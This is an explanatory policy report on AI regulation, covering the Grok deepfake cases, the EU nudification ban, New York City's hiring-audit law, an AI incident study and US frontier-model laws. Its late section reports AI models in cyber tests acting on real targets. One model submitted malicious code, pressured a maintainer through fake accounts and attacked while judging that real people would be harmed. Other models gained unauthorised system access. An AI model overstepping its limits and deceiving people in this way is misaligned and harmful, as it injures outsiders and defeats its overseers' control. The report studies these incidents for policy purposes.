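In February and March, Ofcom's researchers planned to test X and Grok with their own accounts and devices, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026). On 14 October, Ofcom moved to deciding whether X had broken the law. It narrowed the case to illegal content and to how X handles reports and complaints, because X had improved its age checks. Nine months after the episode, Ofcom still hadn't decided whether the complaints system worked for the people who needed it. Before it can find against X, it must issue a provisional decision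 and let the company respond.

Ofcom's chair, Sir Ian Cheshire, told Parliament's Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee that month that the regulator hadn't known what Grok was doing until it investigated. "It just appeared," he said (*Oral evidence*, 2026).

#### Why the UK did not block X

Ofcom can ask a court to make internet providers block a site or to cut off its payments and advertising. *Online Safety Act* (Griffiths, 2026), a letter from Ofcom's head of online safety to a House of Lords committee, explains why these orders are poorly suited to emergencies. Even a temporary order requires nearly as much evidence as a full one, and Ofcom can't begin the process unless the site is still breaking the law. X's announcement of 14 January would have made it harder to show that X was still doing so.

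Griffiths suggests a new power to require a company to take temporary action in urgent cases. California's DMV used such a power to suspend Cruise immediately. Using it calls for care because blocking X would cut off millions of people who had done nothing wrong, and Ofcom warns about freedom of expression. An order to switch off one feature for two weeks would do far less damage and leave time to collect the evidence.

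### The European Commission, national blocks and US states

The European Commission opened its case on 26 January under the Digital Services Act (DSA), which requires very large platforms to identify and reduce the risks their services create. Vergnolle found that X had not assessed Grok in any of its three annual risk reports, although Grok was part of X's service or closely connected to it. In one report, X rated the spread of child abuse images a "low risk item". The case was still undecided on 3 December 2026, and Vergnolle describes strong pressure from the US government to enforce the DSA less.

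Several countries banned Grok, according to a news report republished by LexisNexis. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked it around 10 January without waiting for an investigation, and both restored access by early February after receiving assurances about safeguards. Such a block takes effect within hours and gives the company a reason to negotiate. But it also stops every harmless use of the chatbot, and it can't stop people abroad from editing photos of Indonesians or Malaysians.

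California's attorney general opened an investigation in mid-January and two days later demanded that xAI stop producing such images. The attorney general relied on existing state law and did not need a rule written for chatbots.

### The new EU prohibition

The EU added its ban on such tools to the AI Act in July 2026, and it has applied since 2 December. It covers realistic images, videos and audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts or of that person in sexually explicit activity, made without explicit consent. A parallel ban covers child sexual abuse material. Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, sets out the conditions. Before releasing an image generator, a provider in effect has to work through these questions:

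1. Is the system intended to make such material? If so, the provider can't release it. For sexual images of adults, there is an exception if the people shown consent, and the provider must then have a reliable way to collect and demonstrate that consent.
2. If the system has another purpose, could people foreseeably and repeatedly get such material out of it without significant technical changes?
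3. If they could, does the system have reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent this reliably, and to correct misuse that the provider observes or learns of from others?

The European Parliament and Council list several possible safeguards: cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering prompts and outputs, detecting abuse and letting people report it. The safeguards must match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent such images or sufficiently reduce their likelihood. Work on the filters continues after release, because a provider that learns of a way around them has to respond.

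A filter that stopped 99.9% of 3 million attempts would still let through 3,000 images. By the rule of three, a provider would need about 3,000 tests without a failure to show a failure rate of 0.1% or less, which a large company could afford. Testing for child abuse images is harder, since making them is normally a crime even for a tester. The ban allows such tests only where national law permits them.

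The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but for small companies it is the lower of the two. The money doesn't go to the people in the pictures, but the ban doesn't affect their rights under national law.

#### What the ban leaves out

For adults, the ban doesn't cover partly nude pictures in which no intimate parts are visible. X's restriction of 14 January concerned bikinis and other revealing clothing, so the new rule might have allowed many of the pictures that caused the scandal. The legislators reasonably wanted to protect clothing try-on apps, art and medical uses, but a woman whose colleagues see her in a fake bikini photo may have to rely on other laws.

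Supervision could also be a problem. When an AI system is built into a very large platform, the Commission enforces the ban, starting with the platform's DSA risk assessment. X didn't mention Grok in its assessment. The Commission can still investigate on its own, but it would have to learn of the feature some other way.

The draft guidelines on the ban are open for comment until 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026). NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reported that, the day after the ban took effect, people in the EU could still reach nine of the ten most popular websites for undressing photos. One day is too short to judge a law, but many such sites are small and based abroad, where a European fine is hard to collect.

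Vergnolle asks whether the EU needed another rule when it hadn't enforced the DSA. The ban does add something, because it applies to providers of any size and requires safeguards before release, while the strictest DSA duties apply only to the largest platforms. But it won't help much if cases under it also take most of a year.

### Are the users responsible?

X's position in early January was that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the consequences, as Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) reports. There is a serious case for holding the user responsible, since he picks the victim, knows she hasn't agreed and asks for the picture anyway. If he had used ordinary photo software, few people would blame the company that made it.

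With ordinary software, however, users have to edit the picture themselves, which takes time and skill. Grok did it in moments and posted the result from its own account. Punishing users one by one also requires the police to identify them, some of them abroad, whereas xAI could prevent most of the pictures with one safeguard. Holding the company responsible doesn't excuse the users, since both can be at fault for the same picture.

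The AI Act's ban on use covers few of these users because it applies to deployers, a category that excludes people who use a system privately. The Act therefore deals mainly with the company that supplied the tool, and criminal law has to deal with the man who edits a photo at home to make his neighbour appear naked.

The argument about users is stronger for a provider that took precautions. AlgorithmWatch (2026), a European digital rights group, argued before the ban was final that providers with appropriate safeguards should not be liable when others misuse or break into their systems. It was especially concerned about open-source developers, who can't watch what people do with a model after downloading it. The legislators partly agreed, and require only measures that are reasonable for the particular system, taking into account how the provider released it. xAI would find it hard to use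 this defence for the Grok feature on X, because it ran the model itself and could have changed it or switched it off at any time.

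## New York City's hiring-tool law and the evidence on compliance

New York City has enforced a law on hiring tools since 5 July 2023, whereas the EU's duties for such tools start in December 2027. Under *Local Law 144 of 2021*, an employer that uses a covered tool must have it independently audited for bias, publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool. The EU's AI Act will require much more. *Null Compliance* (2024), a study by researchers at Cornell University and the Data & Society Research Institute, describes New York as the first place in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms, so the city offers early evidence of how employers respond to such duties.

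### Which tools count

The law covers software that uses machine learning, statistics or similar methods to produce a simple output, such as a score, a ranking or a recommendation. The output must also "substantially assist or replace" human judgement in screening applicants or employees seeking promotion. Under the rules that the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection adopted in 2023, this is so only if the employer does one of the following:

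- relies on the output alone
- gives the output more weight than any other criterion
- uses the output to overrule conclusions that people or other evidence had led to

The law covers screening at any stage, even if a person makes the final choice. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023) explains that it doesn't cover searching a CV database for people to invite to apply, because they have not applied for a job. The law applies only to jobs based at an office in the city at least part of the time, and to remote jobs attached to a city office.

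New York's law makes the employer responsible for ensuring that the audit happens, whereas under the AI Act the vendor assesses its own tool. A city has power over local employers but not over software companies based elsewhere. But most employers rent their tools, and neither they nor their auditors can usually inspect the model or its training data. A vendor may commission an independent audit and share it with its customers. An employer can rely on an audit of data pooled from several employers only if it contributed its own data or is using the tool for the first time.

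### What the auditor calculates

The auditor must not have helped to build, sell or use the tool, and must not work for the employer or vendor or have a significant financial interest in either. An employer can rely on an audit for one year. For each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two, the auditor works out the selection rate, which is the share of applicants who go forward. The auditor then calculates

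impact ratio = selection rate of the group / selection rate of the most selected group

With invented numbers:

| | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black women | 100 | 24 | 24% | 0.75 |
| Black men | 100 | 32 | 32% | 1.00 |
| White women | 100 | 32 | 32% | 1.00 |
| White men | 100 | 30 | 30% | 0.94 |

Women have a selection rate of 28% and men 31%, which gives women an impact ratio of 0.90. The ratio for Black applicants compared with white applicants is also 0.90. The low figure for Black women appears only when the race and sex categories are combined.

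The ratio of 0.75 is below the 0.8 threshold of the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb in US discrimination law. A ratio below 0.8 suggests possible discrimination and justifies a closer look, but it doesn't prove discrimination. The rule also ignores sample size. If the tool had selected two more Black women, their ratio would have been 0.81. With 100 applicants in each group, chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one between Black women and Black men about one time in five.

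The city's rules contain a sample audit of 2,571 applicants in which only one ratio falls below 0.8. That ratio is 0.79, for Native American women, and is based on 17 applicants, of whom the tool selected seven. Selecting one more would have raised it to 0.90. The rules also let auditors leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, as this one does. That is reasonable for a group of 17, but because the limit is a percentage, an audit of 100,000 applicants with the same makeup could omit about 660 Native American women, enough to calculate a fairly reliable ratio.

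The method has another weakness for tools that give scores. The auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median, which can miss a disparity among the top scorers. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 52 men and 48 women score above the median. The minimum audit would report an impact ratio of 0.92 for women. If the employer interviews only the top 20, and these are 15 men and five women, the ratio among those interviewed is 0.33, but the minimum audit would not include it.

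Local Law 144 allows an employer to keep using a hiring tool whatever the result of its bias audit. Other laws against discrimination still apply, so a published impact ratio of 0.5 could lead to a lawsuit.

### Notice and fines

At least ten business days before using the tool, the employer must tell candidates who live in the city that it will do so, and which qualifications and characteristics the tool will assess. A general notice on the careers page is enough. The notice must allow candidates to request a different selection process, but the employer doesn't have to provide one unless another law, such as one on disability, requires it. Candidates can also ask in writing what data the tool uses, but they have no right to see their scores.

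The fine is at most $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for later ones, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation. *Null Compliance* puts the theoretical maximum fine at $547,500 a year.

### A search of 391 employers

The researchers randomly selected 391 employers from a list of 511, most of which had recently hired Cornell graduates. In October and November 2023, 155 students searched the employers' websites and their profiles on two job sites, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer, as a determined applicant might. They did not submit applications. The researchers then checked the students' findings.

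| | Employers | Posted an audit | Posted a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising jobs in the city | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Not advertising jobs there at the time | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Only 11 employers had posted both an audit and a notice. Five per cent is a low audit rate, and the rate among employers in general may be lower. The team had found 14 employers with audits in an earlier search and put employers from that search on the list. A random draw of 391 from 511 would pick about 11 of those 14, so more than half of the 18 audits may come from employers the team already knew about. However, the students could not see notices that employers send only after someone applies, and they missed some documents. When the team later wrote to the employers, two supplied audits that it had not seen.

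Most employers in the sample hire graduates for professional jobs. Warehouses and supermarkets, which receive far more applications per recruiter, may behave differently.

### Why a missing audit proves little

The data don't show how many of the 95% of employers without a posted audit broke the law. An employer may have posted no audit because it doesn't use such a tool, has decided that its tool isn't covered, has never heard of the law, is still waiting for an auditor, or prefers to keep its audit private. The researchers call this null compliance, meaning that outsiders can count the employers that comply but can't tell which of the others were required to.

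Employers have discretion because the audit requirement depends on how much weight they give the tool. Suppose two companies use the same CV scorer. One gives the score 40% of the weight, the applicant's experience 30% and a recruiter's reading of the cover letter 30%. The other weights them 33%, 34% and 33%. An applicant gets the same score from both, but only the first company clearly needs an audit. Nobody outside the company can see these weights, and many recruiters could not state their own.

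The compliance rate depends heavily on how many employers the law covers, which is unknown. If 20% of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city used a covered tool, 53 needed an audit, and the 14 that posted one are about a quarter of that group. If only 6% used one, 16 needed an audit and nearly all of them complied. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them. They may well be right, but there is no procedure for challenging their claim.

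The published audits probably show better results than the unpublished ones. Only nine of their 386 impact ratios were below 0.8, but auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that threshold. Several had clients that paid for an audit and then did not publish it. One employer took down an audit with two ratios below 0.8, though it may have stopped using the tool. Employers have a reason to withhold bad results, because publishing them would give evidence to anyone who wants to sue, and a discrimination case can cost far more than the city's fines.

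The law was meant to help applicants decide where to apply. The students often found nothing after clicking through 17 to 19 pages, and the audits they did find contained tables with little explanation. Employers don't have to publish the same ratios for their human recruiters, so an applicant who sees a ratio of 0.85 can't tell whether a person would treat her better or worse than the tool. Amsterdam tried to make that comparison for its caseworkers.

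### How the city checked

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city's enforcement of the law from July 2023 to June 2025. The Comptroller called the enforcement system "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

The department relied mainly on complaints. To test this process, the Comptroller's staff called 311, the city's information line, and tried to report problems with hiring tools. Three quarters of the calls never reached the department. In one case, the operator told the caller to complain to the employer. This account comes from *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, a blog post by Timko and Schmidt for a consulting firm that advises employers on bias audits and so has an interest in stricter enforcement.

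Even a perfect telephone line would not have brought in many complaints. The department asks people who complain to give the name and type of the tool, any notice they received and the violation they suspect. An applicant whom an employer illegally failed to notify has none of this information, and probably doesn't know the employer used a tool.

The department had also reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and the way companies had posted the results. One company may account for several of these. The choice of companies matters more than the count, because the department took them from lists that Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union had made of employers with published audits. Its review therefore could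 not have caught an employer that used a tool and published nothing.

Sources disagree on whether the department could have searched for such employers. *Null Compliance* says the law gave it no power to investigate on its own initiative, while the Comptroller concluded that the law does allow this and that the department rarely did it. The Comptroller's reading seems better, because the department's commissioner can issue subpoenas, as WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) notes.

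### What the city has changed

The department agreed to ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and to part of another. It promised clearer instructions for complaints, staff training, proper tracking, and technical help from the city's technology office in reviewing audits. It also said it would monitor whether employers renew their audits each year, and use interviews and demonstrations of the tools.

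The agency refused to study why it receives so few complaints, set up a way to find violations without complaints, or fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller had identified. It cited limited resources and said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. That lack of evidence is weak reassurance because most of the test calls did not reach the agency.

Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, became commissioner of the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection around the start of 2026. WilmerHale describes a larger budget, more staff, a new research and analytics division and an early focus that includes algorithmic decisions. In a speech shortly before a City Council hearing on AI in October, Levine emphasised enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and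 protections*. The department can now do more of the work it said it could not afford. But employers still decide for themselves whether the law covers their tools, and the department's web page on the law, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, listed no new rule in August 2026 and still stated that enforcement "will begin" in July 2023.

### 480 incidents and nine duties

*Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz, 2026), a broader study, appears to find the same gap between rules and practice for AI in general. The researchers started with 1,365 records in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures. They narrowed these to 480 by keeping only incidents from 2020 to 2026 and removing scams, misinformation, copyright disputes and other cases that had little to do with how an organisation runs a system.

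They then used software to search the reports for signs that the organisation had met nine duties. Two come from the AI Act's articles on monitoring and incident reporting, five from the voluntary NIST framework and two from the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. Words such as "recall" or "shutdown", for example, counted as signs of withdrawal. The main results were:

| Finding | Share | Incidents |
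|---|---|---|
| No evidence of post-market monitoring | 77.1% | 370 |
| Detected by internal monitoring | 5.0% | 24 |
| Some form of recall, suspension or removal | 57.5% | 276 |

The first figure measures what reporters wrote. A journalist covering a chatbot's bad advice has little reason to mention the company's monitoring plan, and if she leaves it out, the method can count the plan as missing. Waymo's own monitoring found the first known school bus incident, but a search of news stories about the police citations might have missed that. A missing audit in New York presents the same difficulty. The researchers distinguish missing evidence from proven violations, but they describe the 77.1% as non-compliance.

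These incidents also could not have been breaches of the monitoring duty, because the EU's high-risk rules had not taken effect when they happened. The GDPR bound companies throughout the period, and the study found that it applied to 219 incidents. In 92.2% of those, the reports contained too little evidence to reach a conclusion, so the method could classify only 17 incidents under the GDPR.

Mumtaz and colleagues also report evidence of a data protection impact assessment, which the GDPR requires for risky uses of personal data, in only 0.4% of incidents. By the study's own count, the GDPR applied to 219 of the 480 incidents. One incident in 219 would be 0.5%, whereas two in 480 is 0.4%, so the calculation seems to wrongly include the 261 incidents to which the GDPR did not apply.

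The 5% figure for internal detection depends on which failures become public. Suppose companies discover 800 of 1,000 failures themselves and eight of these reach the news, while outsiders discover the other 200 and 150 of these do. The database would then hold 158 incidents, and companies would have detected only 5% of them, despite having found 80% of all failures. The true share could also be very low. The researchers acknowledge that the database probably underrepresents problems that companies find and fix quietly.

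The withdrawal figure is more informative, because a suspension is a public event that reporters usually mention. It shows that organisations often pull a system once its failure is in the news. But publicity is a reason to withdraw a system, so 57.5% is probably too high for failures in general. A keyword search can also count a demand for a shutdown as a shutdown. A hurried withdrawal after bad press doesn't show that the organisation had prepared for one.

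#### The 17-fold difference

Mumtaz and colleagues call their comparison of internally and externally detected incidents their most consequential finding. Organisations were at least partly compliant with the monitoring duty in 87.5% of the 24 incidents they detected themselves, against 5.3% of the 456 that outsiders detected.

Much of this difference comes from how the researchers defined compliance. They judged whether an organisation had complied by how the incident was detected and by keywords about monitoring. Internal detection therefore counted towards the label "compliant", and the researchers then found that internally detected incidents were usually compliant. Their significance test (p < 0.001) makes chance an unlikely explanation, but it can't rule out a link created by the coding.

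They give two other reasons for caution: 24 incidents are few, and organisations that monitor their systems may be better run in general. They also found a smaller difference under the NIST framework, where 95.8% of internally detected incidents and 58.1% of the others showed high or moderate alignment. This comparison is less circular, but monitoring is still one of the five NIST duties. A fair test would leave monitoring out of the outcome and measure, for instance, whether organisations that find a fault themselves repair it sooner.

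### Duties on paper and in practice

Neither study shows how many organisations neglect their duties. The evidence from New York shows that few of the employers searched had posted an audit, that applicants could rarely find one, and that for two years the city could not tell who was breaking the law. The incident study shows less. A better study would start with systems in use and survey their deployers about what they do, as the survey of US hospitals did.

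*Null Compliance* recommends removing most of the employer's discretion. The law would cover any tool that turns applicants' data into a score or ranking, however much weight the employer claims to give it, and employers would file audits in a standard format in one public place. The objection is that even a company that gives the score little weight would have to pay for an audit, and would lose a reason to rely on the tool less. At least one employer responded to the law by no longer using such tools for jobs in the city. A cheaper remedy would be to let employers keep their discretion but require them to file a short statement naming the tool and explaining why it isn't covered, which would give the department a list of employers to check.

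Employers would still have a reason to hide bad results. The researchers mention safe harbours, which would prevent an employer's published audit from being used against it. More employers would probably publish, but an applicant who had suffered discrimination could lose some of her best evidence. A narrower version could protect only employers that publish a bad ratio and correct the tool within a fixed time. Raising the fine for concealment would also help, but only if the city looks for employers that have published nothing.

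## Frontier models: duties before public release

New York struggled to enforce its hiring-tool law because nobody outside a company could see whether it used a covered tool. Outsiders know even less about an AI model that only its developer uses. A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the limit of what AI can currently do. Developers often use these models for their own coding and research before any customer has access. This is deployment in the ordinary sense, but most laws on frontier models don't impose their main duties until later.

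Internal models can be well ahead of public ones. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), published in December by Anthropic's chief science officer, charts how well the company's models predict text. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) points out that the charts include three unreleased models, from August, September and November, and that the November model is markedly more capable than Fable 5.2, the company's strongest released model. OpenAI had included an unreleased November model in its own chart two weeks earlier. The charts don't show what staff use these models for.

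### When a model counts as deployed

Three US states have laws on frontier models. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) defines deploying a model as making it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. Providing a model to a third party mainly for research, development or evaluation doesn't count. The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) has a nearly identical definition. New York's RAISE Act follows the same template, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

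Under these definitions, a laboratory has not deployed a model that only its own staff use, even if they use it for a year. Releasing the model to a dozen approved companies counts as deployment, because those companies are third parties and will use it.

The EU's AI Act imposes its duties for general-purpose models when a provider places them on the market, and it exempts research and development before release. Under Recital 97, the duties also don't apply to a provider's own model used in purely internal processes, as long as those processes aren't essential for providing a product or service to others and don't affect people's rights. A model that summarises staff meetings is clearly exempt, but one that writes half the code of a product sold in Europe may well be essential to that product, and the Act doesn't settle whether it is.

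Suppose a large Californian laboratory starts training a model in January. It lets staff use the model for coding from April, gives 12 outside companies access in June and opens it to everyone in September.

- **January:** If the laboratory knows that training will pass the EU's compute threshold, it has two weeks to notify the European Commission.
- **April:** No state requires a report on the day staff start using the model. California does require the laboratory's published safety framework to cover how it reviews risks before using a model "extensively" inside the company.
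- **June:** The laboratory publishes a transparency report in California. If any of the 12 companies is in the EU, its documents for the EU are due too.
- **By early July:** California receives the laboratory's next summary of risks from internal use.
- **September:** The public release requires no new transparency report unless the laboratory has substantially modified the model since June.

The laboratory therefore has little extra paperwork in September, when most people first hear of the model, and almost none in April, when it starts doing real work.

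### Three states and the EU

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU rules for general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applies from | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, framework and audits from 2028 | August 2025 |
| Compute threshold | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over 10²⁶ | Over 10²⁶ | Over 10²⁵ for the strictest duties |
| Main trigger | Access for third parties | As in California | Access for third parties | Placing on the EU market |
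| Documents | Public framework and transparency report | As in California | The same, plus a yearly independent audit | Technical documentation; under the Code of Practice, a safety framework and a model report |
| Internal use | Risk summary to the state every three months | California's template | Risk summary to the state every three months | Mostly exempt if purely internal; the Code covers the whole lifecycle |
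| Incident deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code |

In California and Illinois, a developer must alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

New York's law changed considerably before taking effect. It originally covered only models that had used more than 10²⁶ operations and cost over $100 million in computing. The final version adopts California's definition of a covered model, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The state also now defines "large" developers, which have the most duties, by revenue instead of compute, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. In all three states, a developer is now large if its revenue exceeds $500 million a year. New York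 kept its 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, which Pozza, Scott and White call a marked departure from California's 15 days.

Illinois can fine a large developer up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. For a company just above the $500 million revenue threshold, $1 million is about 0.2% of a year's revenue. The EU can fine a model provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

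People harmed by a model can't sue under the Illinois or New York law, because both expressly leave enforcement to the state. The law firm Wilson Sonsini says California also lets only its attorney general seek civil penalties, though employees can sue over retaliation for whistleblowing.

### What the documents contain

The framework is a large developer's public account of how it manages catastrophic risk. The state laws define this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A model might do so by helping someone make a biological weapon, for example, or by escaping its developer's control. The framework sets out how the developer tests for dangerous abilities, protects unreleased model weights and responds to incidents. It must also cover risks from the developer's own use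 of its models, which widens what companies have to do, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*.

Illinois does not require developers to have a framework until 2028, a year after the rest of its law takes effect. The delay will make little difference to developers that already have one for California.

The transparency report covers a particular model. Every frontier developer lists basic facts such as the model's release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions. A large developer also summarises its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of outside evaluators. It can publish all this when it releases the model, so nobody outside has time to object beforehand. No state agency has to approve the release, whereas a robotaxi company needs permits at each stage. The main legal check is that a large developer must follow its own framework, and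 the state can fine it if it doesn't.

Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) notes that California makes developers publish their reports, while the EU wants disclosures to go directly to regulators. Under the AI Act, providers of the most capable models must evaluate and secure them, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives providers a voluntary way to show that they comply. Signatories give the Commission's AI Office a model report explaining why they consider the remaining risk acceptable. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the Code, while Meta refused and has to show compliance by other means. European officials can learn more about a model than Californian officials do, though the European public may learn less.

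Illinois is the first state to require annual audits of frontier model developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The auditor sees the unredacted documents and can't have a financial interest in the developer. The developer then publishes a redacted version of the auditor's report. But the audit checks whether the developer met the law's requirements, including following its own framework, so a developer with a weak framework could pass.

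Illinois also has a duty that begins before any release. From January 2027, no large developer may "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement. This is the only provision in the Illinois law that clearly forbids internal use until the developer meets a condition. The statement contains only names, addresses, owners and contacts, so officials won't learn from it which models the company is using.

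### How the laws count compute

Developers can estimate a model's training compute before training begins, but nobody can measure its abilities that early. Lawmakers therefore use compute, counted in arithmetic operations, as a first filter.

Under the state laws, a model's training computation includes the original run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. Suppose a developer uses 7 × 10²⁵ operations on the original run and 2 × 10²⁵ on reinforcement learning, for a total of 9 × 10²⁵, just below the threshold. An update that takes another 1.5 × 10²⁵ raises the total to 1.05 × 10²⁶, and the model legally becomes a frontier model, perhaps without a change of name. Customers might never know, since providers often update models without telling them.

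Recital 111 of the EU's AI Act also counts the computing used to generate synthetic training data, which the state laws don't mention. If a developer uses 3 × 10²⁵ operations to have a large model write training text, and 8 × 10²⁵ to train a smaller model on it, the EU total for the smaller model is 1.1 × 10²⁶. A state might count only 8 × 10²⁵. Both totals exceed the EU's threshold of 10²⁵, but only the larger one exceeds the states' threshold of 10²⁶.

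In December 2026, Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic had released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, said the same on X. According to a forum post, *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), McCandlish clarified that the figure includes training after the original run. These models therefore stay below the threshold even when reinforcement learning is counted, as it is under the state laws.

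Anthropic has not said which models it means. Vladimir Nesov, a commenter on the same forum post, thinks the statement is consistent with Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, having used more than 10²⁶ operations. If they did not, the state laws miss some of the most capable models in the world; otherwise, the laws still cover them.

If Anthropic trained a Claude model with 8 × 10²⁵ operations, none of the three states would require a transparency report or incident reports for it, although Illinois encourages developers to report incidents. The model would still fall under the EU's strictest duties, because the EU's compute threshold is a tenth of the states'. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold for these duties if it is capable enough.

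Any fixed compute threshold becomes weaker as AI training becomes more efficient. If the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two thirds each year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train in 2026 would take about 3.3 × 10²⁵ in 2027 and 1.1 × 10²⁵ in 2028. Within two years, a developer could build an equally capable model that no state law covers and that barely reaches the EU threshold.

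OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that laboratories set shared limits based partly on how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training. Such a limit would account for improvements in algorithms. But Kaplan points out that the measure doesn't capture gains from reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn, among other things, to solve science problems and write code. A developer could stay under the limit while making its model much more capable in that later stage.

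The states could solve part of the problem more simply by covering every large developer's most capable model, regardless of how much compute its training used. They already define large developers by revenue. This rule would also cover a rich company whose best model is mediocre, but a short report would be a small burden. The compute threshold would still be useful for covering a start-up that has trained a powerful model but has no revenue yet.

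### A test that reached real people

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was testing how well several models could carry out cyberattacks. The models had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and the usual safeguards against cyber misuse were off. In some runs, models took actions against real people and organisations unconnected to the test.

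The most serious case involved Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake accounts to press its maintainer to accept it. The maintainer did not accept it, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

AISI noticed on 28 July that models had acted outside the test, and it published a report on 4 August. According to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026), AISI reviewed 122 runs and found this behaviour in ten. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts nine affected runs among the 43 that used Mythos 5, or about one in five. At that rate, a trial of ten runs would have had about a 90% chance of revealing the behaviour, so a short trial in a sealed copy of the environment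 would probably have exposed it without involving a stranger.

AISI acknowledged that its own choices had helped make the incident possible, and it no longer routinely leaves internet access on in such tests. But the test environment did not fully explain what happened. When Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulation for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, the model often concluded, for invalid reasons, that the people it was targeting were part of the test. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models behaved similarly. A laboratory that had only questioned the model before giving it work could therefore have received reassuring answers.

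Nobody had deployed the model for this test under the state laws, because access for evaluation doesn't count. Nor would the incident have had to be reported. Illinois recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

- theft of, tampering with or unauthorised access to model weights that leads to death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- loss of control over a model that causes death or injury
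- deception by a model against its own developer to undermine the developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke it, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk

Nobody died or was injured, and the model deceived a stranger rather than its developer. The EU's Code of Practice sets a five-day reporting deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches, but a failed attempt would probably not qualify. The US order on robotaxi crashes has a similar gap for near misses.

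Anthropic found four more incidents in its own records, all from cyber tests built by the same outside partner. In each, a Claude model gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the open internet. Anthropic disclosed three of the incidents in July after searching about 141,000 transcripts. It found the fourth in August, in transcripts that the first search had missed. The fourth incident dated from January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

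The January incident went unnoticed for about seven months. California's 15-day deadline is only 12 days longer than the 72 hours allowed in New York and Illinois, and the Illinois deadline starts when the developer has good reason to believe an incident has happened. For incidents like this one, a duty to search internal records regularly would speed up reporting much more than a shorter deadline. After the fourth discovery, Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million transcripts, used software to narrow them to 9.2 million, and had Claude review those. The review found no other cases as serious. Anthropic also notified everyone affected by the four incidents, which the Illinois law would not have required.

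### Restricted releases and a 14-day wait

Some developers hold models back voluntarily. In November 2026 Anthropic released one underlying model in two forms, according to its announcement, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. Anyone can use Fable 5.2, which has strong safeguards against cyber and biological misuse. Mythos 5.2 is available only to organisations that apply and get approval, for example for security work. These measures limit what malicious customers can do, but they don't protect outsiders from the model's behaviour while the developer or an approved tester is using it.

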